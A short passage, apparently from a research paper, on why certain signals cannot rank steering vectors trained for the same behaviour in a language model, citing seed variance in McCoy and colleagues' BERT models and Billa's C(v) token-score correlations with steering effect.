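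None of these signals helps choose between runs for the same behaviour. Accessibility and noise sensitivity depend only on the frozen model, the layer and the prompts, so ten vectors trained on the same prompts at the same layer get the same score. Changing the random seed also doesn't change whether the examples came from the model's fine-tuning data. Yet runs that start from the same pretrained model can differ greatly, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT models did.

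One of Billa's measurements, the score that C(v) gives the wanted token, does depend on the vector. Across concepts, it correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. It could give different scores to different vectors for the same concept, but Billa computed it only for averaged vectors and did not compare trained vectors for the same concept.
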